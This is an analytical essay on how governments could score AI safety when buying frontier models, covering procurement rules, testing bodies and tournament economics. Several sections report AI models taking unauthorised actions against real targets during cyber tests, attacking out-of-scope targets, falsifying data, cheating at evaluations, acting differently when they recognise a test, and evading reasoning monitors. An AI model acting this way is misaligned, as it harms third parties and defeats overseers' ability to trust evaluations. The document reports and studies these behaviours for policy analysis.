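A new method roughly reverses this. It makes price the threshold and awards the contract to the offer with the highest technical rating, as long as its price is fair and reasonable. According to slides published by the Society of American Military Engineers (2026), the method suits purchases where the government decides in advance that trading quality against price would not benefit it. The method rewards capability alone unless safety is part of the technical rating, in which case a developer could spend more on safety and pass on the cost without being at a disadvantage to a cheaper rival.

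The rewrite also allows phased competitions, in which officials eliminate bidders in stages. An agency could check safety documents from every bidder and do expensive testing only on the finalists.

A less noticed change, to the definition of "deficiency," affects how an agency can set a threshold. Under the old definition, several significant weaknesses could together count as a deficiency if they made the risk of failure unacceptably high. Koses notes that the new definition drops the reference to unacceptable risk. National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026) explains that a deficiency under the proposed rule is a failure to conform to a material term of the solicitation. An official who finds four moderate safety problems in A's model may therefore be unable to treat them together as a deficiency. An agency that wants a safety minimum should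 write it into the solicitation as a material requirement.

Officials also have more freedom to help a developer meet that minimum. According to GSA's summary, they must negotiate with each responsible developer still in contention. This is stricter than George Mason University's account suggested. But they can then hold more talks with one developer without going back to the others. If A is five points short on safety, the agency can ask it to fix the problem before deciding.

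### What the White House memos add

Under OMB's April 2025 memo on buying AI, agencies should check offers for previously unidentified AI risks before choosing a supplier. The memo does not set a weight for safety or specify how any such risks should affect an offer's score. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had asked for something closer to a scored criterion. Its *FLI Response to OMB* proposed that agencies favour the bids that best minimised identified risks in the setting where they would use the system.

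*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a 2024 memo by the previous OMB director, Shalanda Young, instead tied contracts to minimum practices. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to make contracts comply with those practices if the AI could affect people's rights or safety. The 2025 memo replaced Young's but kept the general approach for high-impact uses.

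OMB's December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), has stronger requirements, although they are mainly about political bias. It tells agencies to put terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in every new solicitation for a large language model. Agencies should make the relevant terms "material to eligibility and payment", so a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The Department of Energy (2026) has made the memo mandatory policy for its own purchases. Civilian agencies therefore have a neutrality threshold in every purchase of a language model, but no equivalent threshold for resistance to dangerous misuse.

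The memo could still help an agency that wants to score safety. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy and at least one summary document on the model, system or data. These summaries often cover known risks, the steps taken to reduce them and test scores. Vought requires the documents so that agencies can check for bias, but a footnote lets agencies use them more broadly to compare offers if the solicitation includes relevant criteria. An agency could therefore add a safety criterion and score it partly on documents it already has to collect.

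The weakness is that developers write those documents themselves, which is similar to the self-evaluation Hickok criticizes. The memo also expires two years after issue unless OMB extends it, and it encourages but does not require agencies to apply it to national security systems.

### The United Kingdom and California

In the United Kingdom, the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires public bodies to choose the "most advantageous tender". The earlier wording was "most economically advantageous", and dropping "economically" makes it clearer that the cheapest offer need not win. A buyer must publish its criteria, how it will assess them and their relative importance. It can also set conditions that suppliers must meet to take part, so British law allows both a safety threshold and a safety weight.

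However, the criteria must relate to the subject matter of the contract. Tests of the model on offer clearly meet this requirement, but a developer's record with other models, or the share of its budget spent on safety research, might be harder to justify. A careful buyer would ask how the developer's practices will affect the service it is paying for.

California has moved towards a threshold based on vendors' own statements. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to develop certifications in which AI vendors would attest to their safeguards against harms such as illegal content and bias. Such a certification may exclude developers with no safeguards to describe, but it would not by itself favor those whose safeguards work better.

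### A safety review before any contract

The most ambitious recent US proposal would make a government safety review a threshold for all federal contracts. In a letter to President Trump on 11 May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the administration to give contracts only to developers whose models had gone through a pre-deployment evaluation and received a "greenlight for release". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, would help develop the evaluation methods. The review would examine whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and possibly other risks such as models evading oversight.

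One objection is cost, especially for small firms. A review that took $2 million of staff time and computing power would equal 2% of a $100 million training budget but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that makes $5 million a year. To address this, the group proposes covering only developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The largest developers already take part in something similar. Godoy (2026) reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that CAISI reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

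The exemption addresses most of the objection about direct costs, but it depends on a developer's size, not on what its model can do. A small firm that adapted a powerful, freely available model could sell it to an agency without review. Small firms could still suffer indirectly because, as Vought points out, agencies often get language models through resellers and integrators. If a large developer's model failed its review, a small company that had built a federal product on it might lose that business.

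Delay may cost large developers more than the testing does. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a two-month review takes up a third of the time before the next model arrives. The developer therefore has a strong reason to submit early and fix problems quickly, but also a reason to lobby for an easy test.

The proposal also has the usual limits of a threshold. If all the large developers pass, none gains an advantage. If they all fail, the government has to go without frontier models or lower the bar, and developers can guess that it would probably lower the bar. The threat of exclusion is most convincing when only one developer fails. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted a public catalogue of methods and findings for comparing developers. Agencies could use those findings in a scored criterion, so developers would still gain from doing better than the threshold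 requires.

The administration chose a voluntary system, under an order that Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, identifies as Executive Order 14409, released on 2 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be covered, and developers can then submit them for review before release. Under this arrangement, a developer that declines keeps its eligibility for contracts.

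By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation had set out a plan for legislation in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The federal government would set binding minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they test for and respond to serious risks. Government examiners would check whether developers followed them. The plan covers a developer only if it has both used a very large amount of computing power on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in a year, so revenue alone would no longer be enough for a company to be covered.

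The minimum would also rise over time. Regulators would review it on a fixed cycle and could raise it when a developer showed that stronger measures were feasible, but they could not lower it. This partly makes up for the fact that a threshold doesn't reward developers for exceeding it, because B's extra safety could become the next cycle's minimum and force A to catch up. But C, which is already ahead of B, might not reveal a new safeguard if doing so would commit it to paying for that safeguard indefinitely, whereas a scored criterion would give C a reason to reveal it.

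## Measuring safety well enough to rank developers

The scoring examples so far assumed that every developer's safety mark was accurate. Real marks contain error, which can change who wins a close competition. In the cyber-defence purchase, B and C had safety marks of 85 and 92. With weights of 45/30/25, B led by 1.85 points in the total, so C would overtake it if the gap between their safety marks were overstated by about six points. If the standard error of that gap (the typical size of the error) is eight points, C wins about 22% of the time because of measurement error.

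An agency could draw its marks from several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Does it cover all bidders alike? | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release | Public testing bodies | Only those that agree to take part | Submit a version unlike the one it sells, or train on similar tasks |
| System cards, published with each new model | The developer | No, each developer picks its own tests | Choose flattering tests and comparisons |
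| Outside audits | Firms and non-profits that the developer lets in | Rarely, because access and time vary | Restrict access, or choose a friendly auditor |
| Incident records | Developers, victims, journalists and public databases | No, because use and disclosure vary | Look less hard and report less |
| Published gradings | Mostly advocacy and research groups | Yes, for the companies on the list | Publish policies that earn marks without changing practice |

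### Government tests and Executive Order 14409

CAISI, the US testing body, has signed voluntary agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the new agreements provide for pre-release evaluations and other research.

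All four winners of the 2025 defence awards are among the five, so CAISI could in principle give the Defense Department a common test of its main suppliers. But a ranking needs results that buyers can use and developers can respond to. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* reports that in June, days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, news emerged that the administration had asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its model assessments.

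Some of CAISI's work is still public. Its UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists on its blog a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability, which is of little help to an agency choosing among American developers.

The executive order adds a second channel, a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", as quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before release. An earlier draft set the review window at 90 days, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* explains that Trump withdrew that draft over worries about competition with China.

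The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order never defines "advanced cyber capabilities", apparently leaving the definition to the classified process, and that the government will share results with developers only as it considers appropriate. A developer might therefore never learn its own result, let alone a rival's, and it can't work towards a score it doesn't know. It is also unclear whether a high score on a hacking test should count for or against a developer, since it means the model is good at hacking, which one agency would treat as a danger and another as a reason to buy.

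No public document makes results from CAISI or the classified process an award criterion, and no award covered so far is known to have depended on them. TechTarget cautions that the review may not stay voluntary in practice for companies bidding for government contracts. An official with the right clearance could consult the results privately. In a ranked competition, that would conflict with the duty to judge offers solely on the published factors, unless the solicitation had mentioned such tests. In a looser form of award, little would prevent it.

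### What developers and their auditors report

System cards are far more detailed than anything the US government publishes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help), unauthorised actions, deception and many other topics. It includes unflattering results, such as Astra being better than its predecessor at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

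The card is still a poor basis for comparing bidders. Its comparisons are mostly with OpenAI's older models, and OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones because the tests and graders keep changing. Scores from an OpenAI card and an Anthropic card are even harder to compare.

The choice of test prompts also affects how developers rank. OpenAI built one set of jailbreak prompts by having attacker models break its past models, then reported that Astra resisted the prompts much better than those models had. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores are to be expected, since the prompts were written to defeat them. It sensibly drew half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. But if an agency used this set for every bidder, only Astra would have trained against attacks from the same family.

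Outside auditors don't have the developer's stake in the result, but they depend on the developer for access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. It had no such access for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, so it had to use an older model for part of its comparison. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing. The thanks may be deserved, but auditors also have a reason to be polite to a developer whose goodwill they rely on for future work.

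In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, which suggests that Anthropic did not rig the exercise. Anthropic also admitted that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models on tasks that used external tools. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in tests of false statements. Those refusals would have helped Claude's score if an evaluator counted only falsehoods, but hurt it if the evaluator counted useful answers.

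### Incident records and company grades

Incident records describe real events, but they are hard to count. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* is a single entry covering 19 unauthorised actions by two developers' models during a British government test. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) logs the launch of a model as an incident or hazard, with a summary marked as AI-generated. A simple tally would give the launch and the 19 actions the same weight.

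Even a careful count of incidents can mislead unless it is adjusted for how much each model is used. If Alder's model has six incidents in 300 million hours of use and Cedar's has three in 50 million, Cedar's has half as many incidents but three times the rate.

Incident records also depend on how thoroughly each developer looks for incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own evaluations. A developer that never checked its logs would have had nothing to disclose. If an agency deducts marks for each recorded incident, developers benefit from investigating less. The agency would do better to score how quickly and fully a developer reports incidents, and to treat concealment as grounds for exclusion.

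Published safety grades come closest to judging companies by one standard. A panel of outside experts assigns the letter grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, using public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. An agency can learn something about a developer's practices from grades like these, which it can't from tests of a model. But a company can raise its grade by publishing a better policy before it behaves any differently, and a losing bidder would surely object to an advocacy group's opinion deciding a public contract. A company-wide grade also might not be allowed under the British rule that criteria must relate to the contract.

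### Two developers under one test

AISI accidentally produced the kind of result a ranking would need, a comparison of models from different developers on the same task. In July 2026 it ran a cyber-security exercise 122 times with seven models, and found that in 10 runs an agent (a model working on a task by itself) had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two, both from one run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

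| | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The gap between the two developers' models is 18.1 percentage points. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ measured over *n*₁ and *n*₂ independent runs, the usual 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ).

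That is about 13 points, so the true gap plausibly lies between 5 and 31 points. A method better suited to small counts gives a range of 3 to 33. If the two models were equally prone to this behaviour, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time. An evaluator could rank Sol ahead on these numbers, but with little idea of how far.

The runs were not independent. AISI says the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, and that later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. If the linked runs are only as informative as half as many independent runs, the margin of error grows from 13 points to 19 and the range includes zero.

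In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also made the task look unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond the intended scope. If Mythos 5 had more than its share of those runs, part of the gap is due to AISI's mistake. OpenAI adds that the agents had no explicit rules for using the open internet.

The five models' clean records are limited evidence of safety because the models averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in 28% of runs has a one-in-20 chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

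So the August results are only moderate evidence for a narrow claim, that Mythos 5 did this more often than Sol in that exercise. I would be uneasy if an agency used them to rate Anthropic below OpenAI on safety.

More runs would help, and they needn't cost much. Evaluators need about 900 independent runs of each model to tell a 20% rate from a 15% rate four times out of five. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in another AISI exercise, published in December, successful runs cost a median of $168 for one OpenAI model and $429 for another. At those prices, 900 runs would cost roughly $150,000 to $390,000 per model, which is small beside a $200 million award. The runs would also need equal computing budgets, because models in one AISI test kept making progress as their budgets grew. That test gave some models up to 100 million tokens (the chunks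 of text a model processes) and others only 10 million.

Some differences between developers' scores are too small to justify ranking one above the other. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, in AISI's tests, OpenAI's model succeeded on 71.4% of expert tasks and Anthropic's on 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. These scores measure capability, but safety scores that differ by less than the margin of error should also count as a tie.

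### Choosing the test can mean choosing the winner

AISI's September results cover three models, all from OpenAI, so they don't add a second comparison between developers, but they do show how much a safety ranking depends on the test. In simulations with no live systems, GPT-6 Astra was the least safe of the three. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

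OpenAI rated Astra safer than Sol. When it replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with each model, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Apollo also found Astra safer, by a much wider margin. In its simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100.

All of these results could be right. Ordinary coding and a nearly impossible hacking task can lead a model to misbehave in different ways, and a labour ministry would care more about the first. But an agency that chooses its test after seeing the results can choose the winner. Before developers submit their offers, the agency should name the behaviours it will score.

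The wording of the instructions also affects scores. AISI results in OpenAI's system card show Astra attacking out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When AISI explicitly ruled it out, the count fell to 2 of 500, a drop of 11.6 percentage points with a margin of error of about three. A clearer instruction changed one model's score by almost two-thirds of the August gap between Anthropic's model and OpenAI's. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security vendor's commentary, fairly notes that good behaviour in the tested settings doesn't prove Astra will respect its limits everywhere.

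### The bare model and the product on sale

AISI ran these tests with the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity, switched off. Testers remove the filters to find out what the underlying model can do, which is useful for a government worried that someone might steal the model or defeat the filters. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) says the new CAISI agreements likewise allow developers to hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards.

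A ministry, however, buys the model and its safeguards together. Suppose Alder's bare model takes a forbidden action in 30% of test runs and its filter stops 95% of those actions, so the product fails in 1.5% of runs. Cedar's bare model takes a forbidden action in 10% of runs, but its filter stops only 70% of them, so its product fails in 3%. Cedar would rank higher in a test of bare models, even though Alder's product fails half as often. A developer that had spent heavily on filters would get no credit for them in such a test.

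The developers make this objection themselves. In AISI's December exercise, two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. The network had no human defenders, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

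For some purchases, though, the bare result is more accurate. A defence agency that demands a model with few refusals and no usage limits is asking the developer to remove some of the safeguards that cause the difference between the two results. In the example above, removing the filters would leave Cedar's product three times as safe as Alder's. The agency should test the configuration the contract calls for.

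Testing finished products is feasible. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a released product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. Combining them with another technique produced an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI also measures how long its experts need to find a general way around a model's safeguards. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though AISI could still bypass every system it tested and protection varied across companies, according to DSIT's UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Hours of expert effort is a promising measure for awarding contracts because it applies to the product as sold and developers can improve it by building better protection.

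### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Apollo found that at one setting Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting the figure was 50.6%. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

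When models can recognise tests, the less safe model can rank higher even if no developer cheats. Suppose Birch's model misbehaves in 8% of real tasks but recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate is 4%. Cedar's model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks and recognises a tenth of the tests, so its measured rate is 4.5%. Birch scores better on safety, although its model misbehaves more often in real tasks. This could happen simply because Birch trained its model on many tasks that resembled tests.

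OpenAI partly addressed this problem when it replayed past coding tasks by excluding every case where either model's reasoning showed signs of recognising an evaluation. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check catches only awareness that a model writes down, and the same system card reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does.

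Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that correctly decides its targets are simulated may attack them more freely. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting, so a model's belief that it was being tested doesn't fully excuse its behaviour.

AISI found that every model it tested also tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cyber evaluations, by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate as 12.6%. Evaluators therefore have to read what a model did as well as check whether it succeeded, which takes much more staff time than counting passes.

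### Scores that go out of date

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the newer model showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and that the company adjusted the model's refusals after observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". A ministry that scored the September model and received the November one would have relied on a result that no longer applied. Sol's good results in August would have been an equally poor guide to Astra.

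Tests also become outdated, because a test can't rank serious bidders once they all get full marks or all get none. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his team had expected the December exercise to last much longer than it did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older one in all 11 that finished.

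Despite these problems, an agency could include a modest safety criterion. It could test all its finalists within the same few weeks, in the configuration it means to buy, on tasks that no developer has seen. It could announce in advance which behaviours it will score and how many runs it will do, and treat any gap within the margin of error as a tie. Safety scores would then affect the award mainly when differences were large and repeated, rather than due to chance. The agency would still need to re-test updates after the award, and developers might neglect safety work that the tests don't pick up.

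Evidence about a developer's practices would still be less objective, because evaluators would have to judge plans, documents and past conduct, as they do in most large purchases.

### NASA's 2014 crew competition

In 2014 NASA held a ranked competition to choose companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing, SpaceX and Sierra Nevada bid. Price counted most, followed by mission suitability (which covered technical and managerial quality) and past performance. The prices below come from GAO's decision on the challenge that followed.

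| | Mission suitability | Past performance | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Excellent in both main areas | Very high | $3.01 billion | Won |
| SpaceX | Very good | High | $1.75 billion | Won |
| Sierra Nevada | Below Boeing | Below Boeing | $2.55 billion | Lost |

William Gerstenmaier, the selecting official, received the evaluators' results in August and held a follow-up meeting to question them, according to the selection statement reprinted in *NASA Releases Commercial Crew Source Selection Statement* (Cowing, 2015). Spaceflight Now's *NASA outlines why it passed over Sierra Nevada* (2015) reports that he wrote that Boeing was the "strongest of all three proposals in both mission suitability and past performance" and that its spacecraft design was fairly mature. SpaceX had the best price. SpaceNews also reports doubts about whether any of the three could keep to schedule.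 NASA announced that GAO had denied Sierra Nevada's protest of the awards. Boeing's contract was worth $4.229 billion, according to NASA's award notice (2015), and SpaceX's about $2.6 billion.

SpaceX did better than Boeing in flight, reversing the earlier order. SpaceX lost a capsule in a ground test in April 2019, with nobody aboard, but it carried two astronauts to the station in May 2020 and began regular crew flights that November. Boeing's first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, failed to reach the station because of a software error, and its second succeeded in 2022. When Boeing carried two astronauts in June 2024, the capsule had thruster failures and helium leaks, so NASA brought it back empty and returned the astronauts in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

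One case can't show that proposal scores are worthless. A reversal like this one would happen in one comparison out of five if such scores put the safer of two bidders first 80% of the time, and in one out of two if they were no better than a coin toss. Someone who began with even odds between those two views should now put about 71% on the coin toss, which is far from proof. Mission suitability also covered more than safety, and Sierra Nevada never flew a crew, so nobody knows whether its lower rating was deserved.

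The case is better evidence about what reviewers can learn from documents. NASA's evaluators were experienced, could study a record of past work, and were judging a kind of spacecraft that engineers had been building for half a century. They still gave the higher rating to the company whose capsule later returned without its crew. It took test flights to expose the faults, and NASA could rely on the other company's capsule because it had hired both.

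## Sizing the prize: what rank-based awards do to safety spending

An agency that can rank developers on safety still has to make a higher rank worth the expense. How much a developer will spend on safety depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser, and on how much an extra safety point raises its chance of winning.

The usual way to work this out comes from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). They wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day he becomes president, even though his skills can't have tripled overnight. Their answer was that the president's salary is a prize that makes the people below him work harder.

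### From a prize to a level of effort

Suppose two developers with the same costs compete for a contract, and the one with the higher safety mark wins. Each can add *x* points to its mark through safety investment, at a cost of *c x*²/2, so each point costs more than the last, and the *x*th costs about *c x*. Testing error then moves each mark up or down at random, with a standard deviation of *s* points. The winner gains *W* more than the loser. Take *W* = $200 million, *s* = 10 points and, purely as an illustration, *c* = $0.5 million.

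The result depends on the gap between the two marks. Both marks contain error, so the error in the gap has a standard deviation of *s*√2, or about 14 points. If the developers make the same effort, each has an even chance. One more point from either of them then raises its chance of winning by

1 / (2 *s* √π),

which is the height of the gap's bell curve at zero. With *s* = 10 that is 2.82 percentage points, and 2.82% of $200 million is $5.64 million. A developer will keep adding points until the next one costs more than that, so it stops where

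*c x* = *W* / (2 *s* √π).

Dividing $5.64 million by $0.5 million gives about 11.3 points. Each developer spends $31.8 million for an even chance at $200 million, which leaves it with an expected $68.2 million. Neither would gain by spending less. A developer that spent nothing while its rival added 11.3 points would still win 21% of the time, but that chance is worth only $42.5 million.

Both developers have the same even chance of winning as if neither had spent anything, so they would gladly agree not to spend the combined $63.7 million. But the spending gives the public two safer models, including one that the loser still sells to other customers.

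Effort depends only on the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. If the agency also paid each bidder $2 million for taking part, neither would add a point, because each would get the money whether it won or lost. As Lazear and Rosen explain, the level of the prizes affects only whether a contestant enters.

The calculation assumes that safety alone decides the ranking, that the developers start out equal, and that each cares only about its expected profit. It also assumes that they know the prize in advance and believe officials will follow the ranking, though officials may not.

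### Changing the prize, the noise and the number of rivals

The table changes one assumption at a time. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the winner takes everything in every row except the one on sharing.

| | Value of one more point | Points each developer adds | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.64 | 11.3 | 31.8 |
| *W* = $50 million | 1.41 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| *W* = $400 million | 11.28 | 22.6 | 127.3 |
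| *s* = 20 points | 2.82 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Three developers | 5.64 | 11.3 | 31.8 |
| Four developers | 5.15 | 10.3 | 26.5 |
| Ten developers | 3.08 | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| Two developers share $200 million 60/40 | 1.13 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Effort is proportional to the prize and inversely proportional to the noise in the tests, so an agency can double effort by either doubling the prize or halving the noise. Reducing the noise is much cheaper. Four times as many independent runs halve the sampling error, and 3,600 runs would cost less than $2 million per model at the prices of AISI's cyber exercise. But more runs don't help if the agency has picked the wrong test.

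The noise can also be too small. With *s* = 5, each developer would, according to the formula, spend $127 million to add 22.6 points, for an expected return of $100 million. A developer would rather stay out, so the formula no longer describes what happens. Lazear and Rosen note that a contest of this kind works only if chance plays a significant part. With these figures, the formula fails when *s* drops below about 5.7 points, which corresponds to an error of about eight points in the gap, the same error assumed for the cyber-defence purchase. In such a precise test, the developers would have to guess each other's plans, and one might spend heavily while the other gave up.

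Adding a third developer lowers everyone's chance of winning from a half to a third, but one more point is worth just as much as before. Its value starts to fall with the fourth developer, and then only slowly. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) explains that in a small field, a contestant that knows its own result still can't be certain of its rank, because rank also depends on how lucky the others were. Governments choose among so few developers that this uncertainty will always apply.

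### Splitting the award

Governments often want more than one supplier, so they need to know how splitting the award affects effort. *The psychology of prizes* (2024) gives a method for any number of ranks. For each rank, the method multiplies the prize by how much one more point changes the chance of finishing there, then adds up the results. With four equal developers and *s* = 10, one more point raises the chance of coming first by 2.57 percentage points and of coming second by 0.74, and lowers the chance of coming third by 0.74 and of coming last by 2.57.

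We can use these figures to compare two policies. In the first, the winners share $200 million equally. In the second, every winner gets $200 million, so the government pays more as it adds winners.

| Winners among four developers | Value of one more point if winners share $200 million | Value if each winner gets $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| One | $5.15 million | $5.15 million |
| Two | $3.32 million | $6.63 million |
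| Three | $1.72 million | $5.15 million |
| Four | Nothing | Nothing |

Every extra winner weakens the incentive when the total budget is fixed, but two winners produce more effort than one when the size of each award is fixed. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) finds the same pattern for large fields with a fixed prize per winner. Effort is greatest when half the contestants win, if the noise is symmetric and small errors are more likely than large ones.

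CDAO's four equal awards of 2025 match the bottom row, where an extra point of safety is worth nothing to a developer. If CDAO had made only two awards, each with the same $200 million ceiling, to the two safest of the four developers, the combined ceiling would have been half as large. An extra point of safety would then have been worth $6.63 million, assuming the whole ceiling was profit. An agency that needs all four suppliers can still give them unequal shares. Splitting $200 million into shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% makes an extra point worth $1.69 million, about a third of its value when one developer takes everything.

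An equal split can also reward effort if a developer might fail to qualify. In *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024), the buyer ranks contestants but pays only those that meet a minimum standard. One scheme in the paper pays each of the *n* contestants 1/*n* of the budget if it passes. With four developers and $200 million, passing is worth $50 million. Test error gives developers a reason to aim above the minimum. One more point is worth about $2.0 million to a developer with an even chance of passing, but only about $270,000 to one already 20 points above the minimum. An equal split therefore needs a demanding minimum and an agency willing to exclude developers that miss it.

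Real companies may weigh possible losses and gains differently. A developer whose staff and systems already depend on a government contract might fear losing its share more than it would value a bigger one. *The psychology of prizes* finds that aversion to losses can lower effort as well as raise it, depending on the prizes and the noise.

### When safety is only part of the score

No agency is likely to choose a general-purpose model on safety alone. Suppose the total is 30% safety and 70% everything else, and that the developers are equally uncertain about both parts, with a standard deviation of 10 points for each. One more point of safety now adds 0.3 points to the total. It is worth

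0.3 × *W* / (2 *S* √π),

where *S* is the standard deviation of the whole total, here √(3² + 7²), or about 7.6 points. That comes to $2.22 million, and each developer adds 4.4 points of safety. At a weight of 10%, a point is worth $620,000 and each adds 1.2.

When safety carries 30% of the weight, a point on the rest of the offer is worth $5.19 million, more than twice as much as a safety point. If both kinds of point cost the same to earn and draw on the same engineers, most of the engineers will work on capability. An agency might therefore add a safety criterion, double the contract's value to show that it is serious, and find that most of the extra effort goes into capability.

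Uneven competition weakens the incentive further. If one developer in the baseline case starts 20 points ahead, one more point is worth only $2.08 million to either developer, because the leader will probably win anyway. Lazear and Rosen suggest handicaps for contestants whose ability everyone knows. A handicap would restore the incentive here too, but the developer with the better offer would probably protest if the government took 20 points off it.

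### A $200 million award beside a developer's revenue

The baseline treats the $200 million contract as pure gain, but that figure is revenue. At the 20% profit margin used earlier for the defence orders, the winner makes a profit of $40 million. A point of safety is then worth $1.13 million, even if safety alone decides the ranking, and each developer adds 2.3 points of safety. If all of the $2.0 million that CDAO initially committed to OpenAI were profit, a point would be worth about $56,000.

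A $200 million contract spread over two years brings in $100 million a year. That is 1% of the $10 billion a year in revenue that OpenAI reported in June 2025, and it would be 0.2% for a developer with annual sales of $50 billion.

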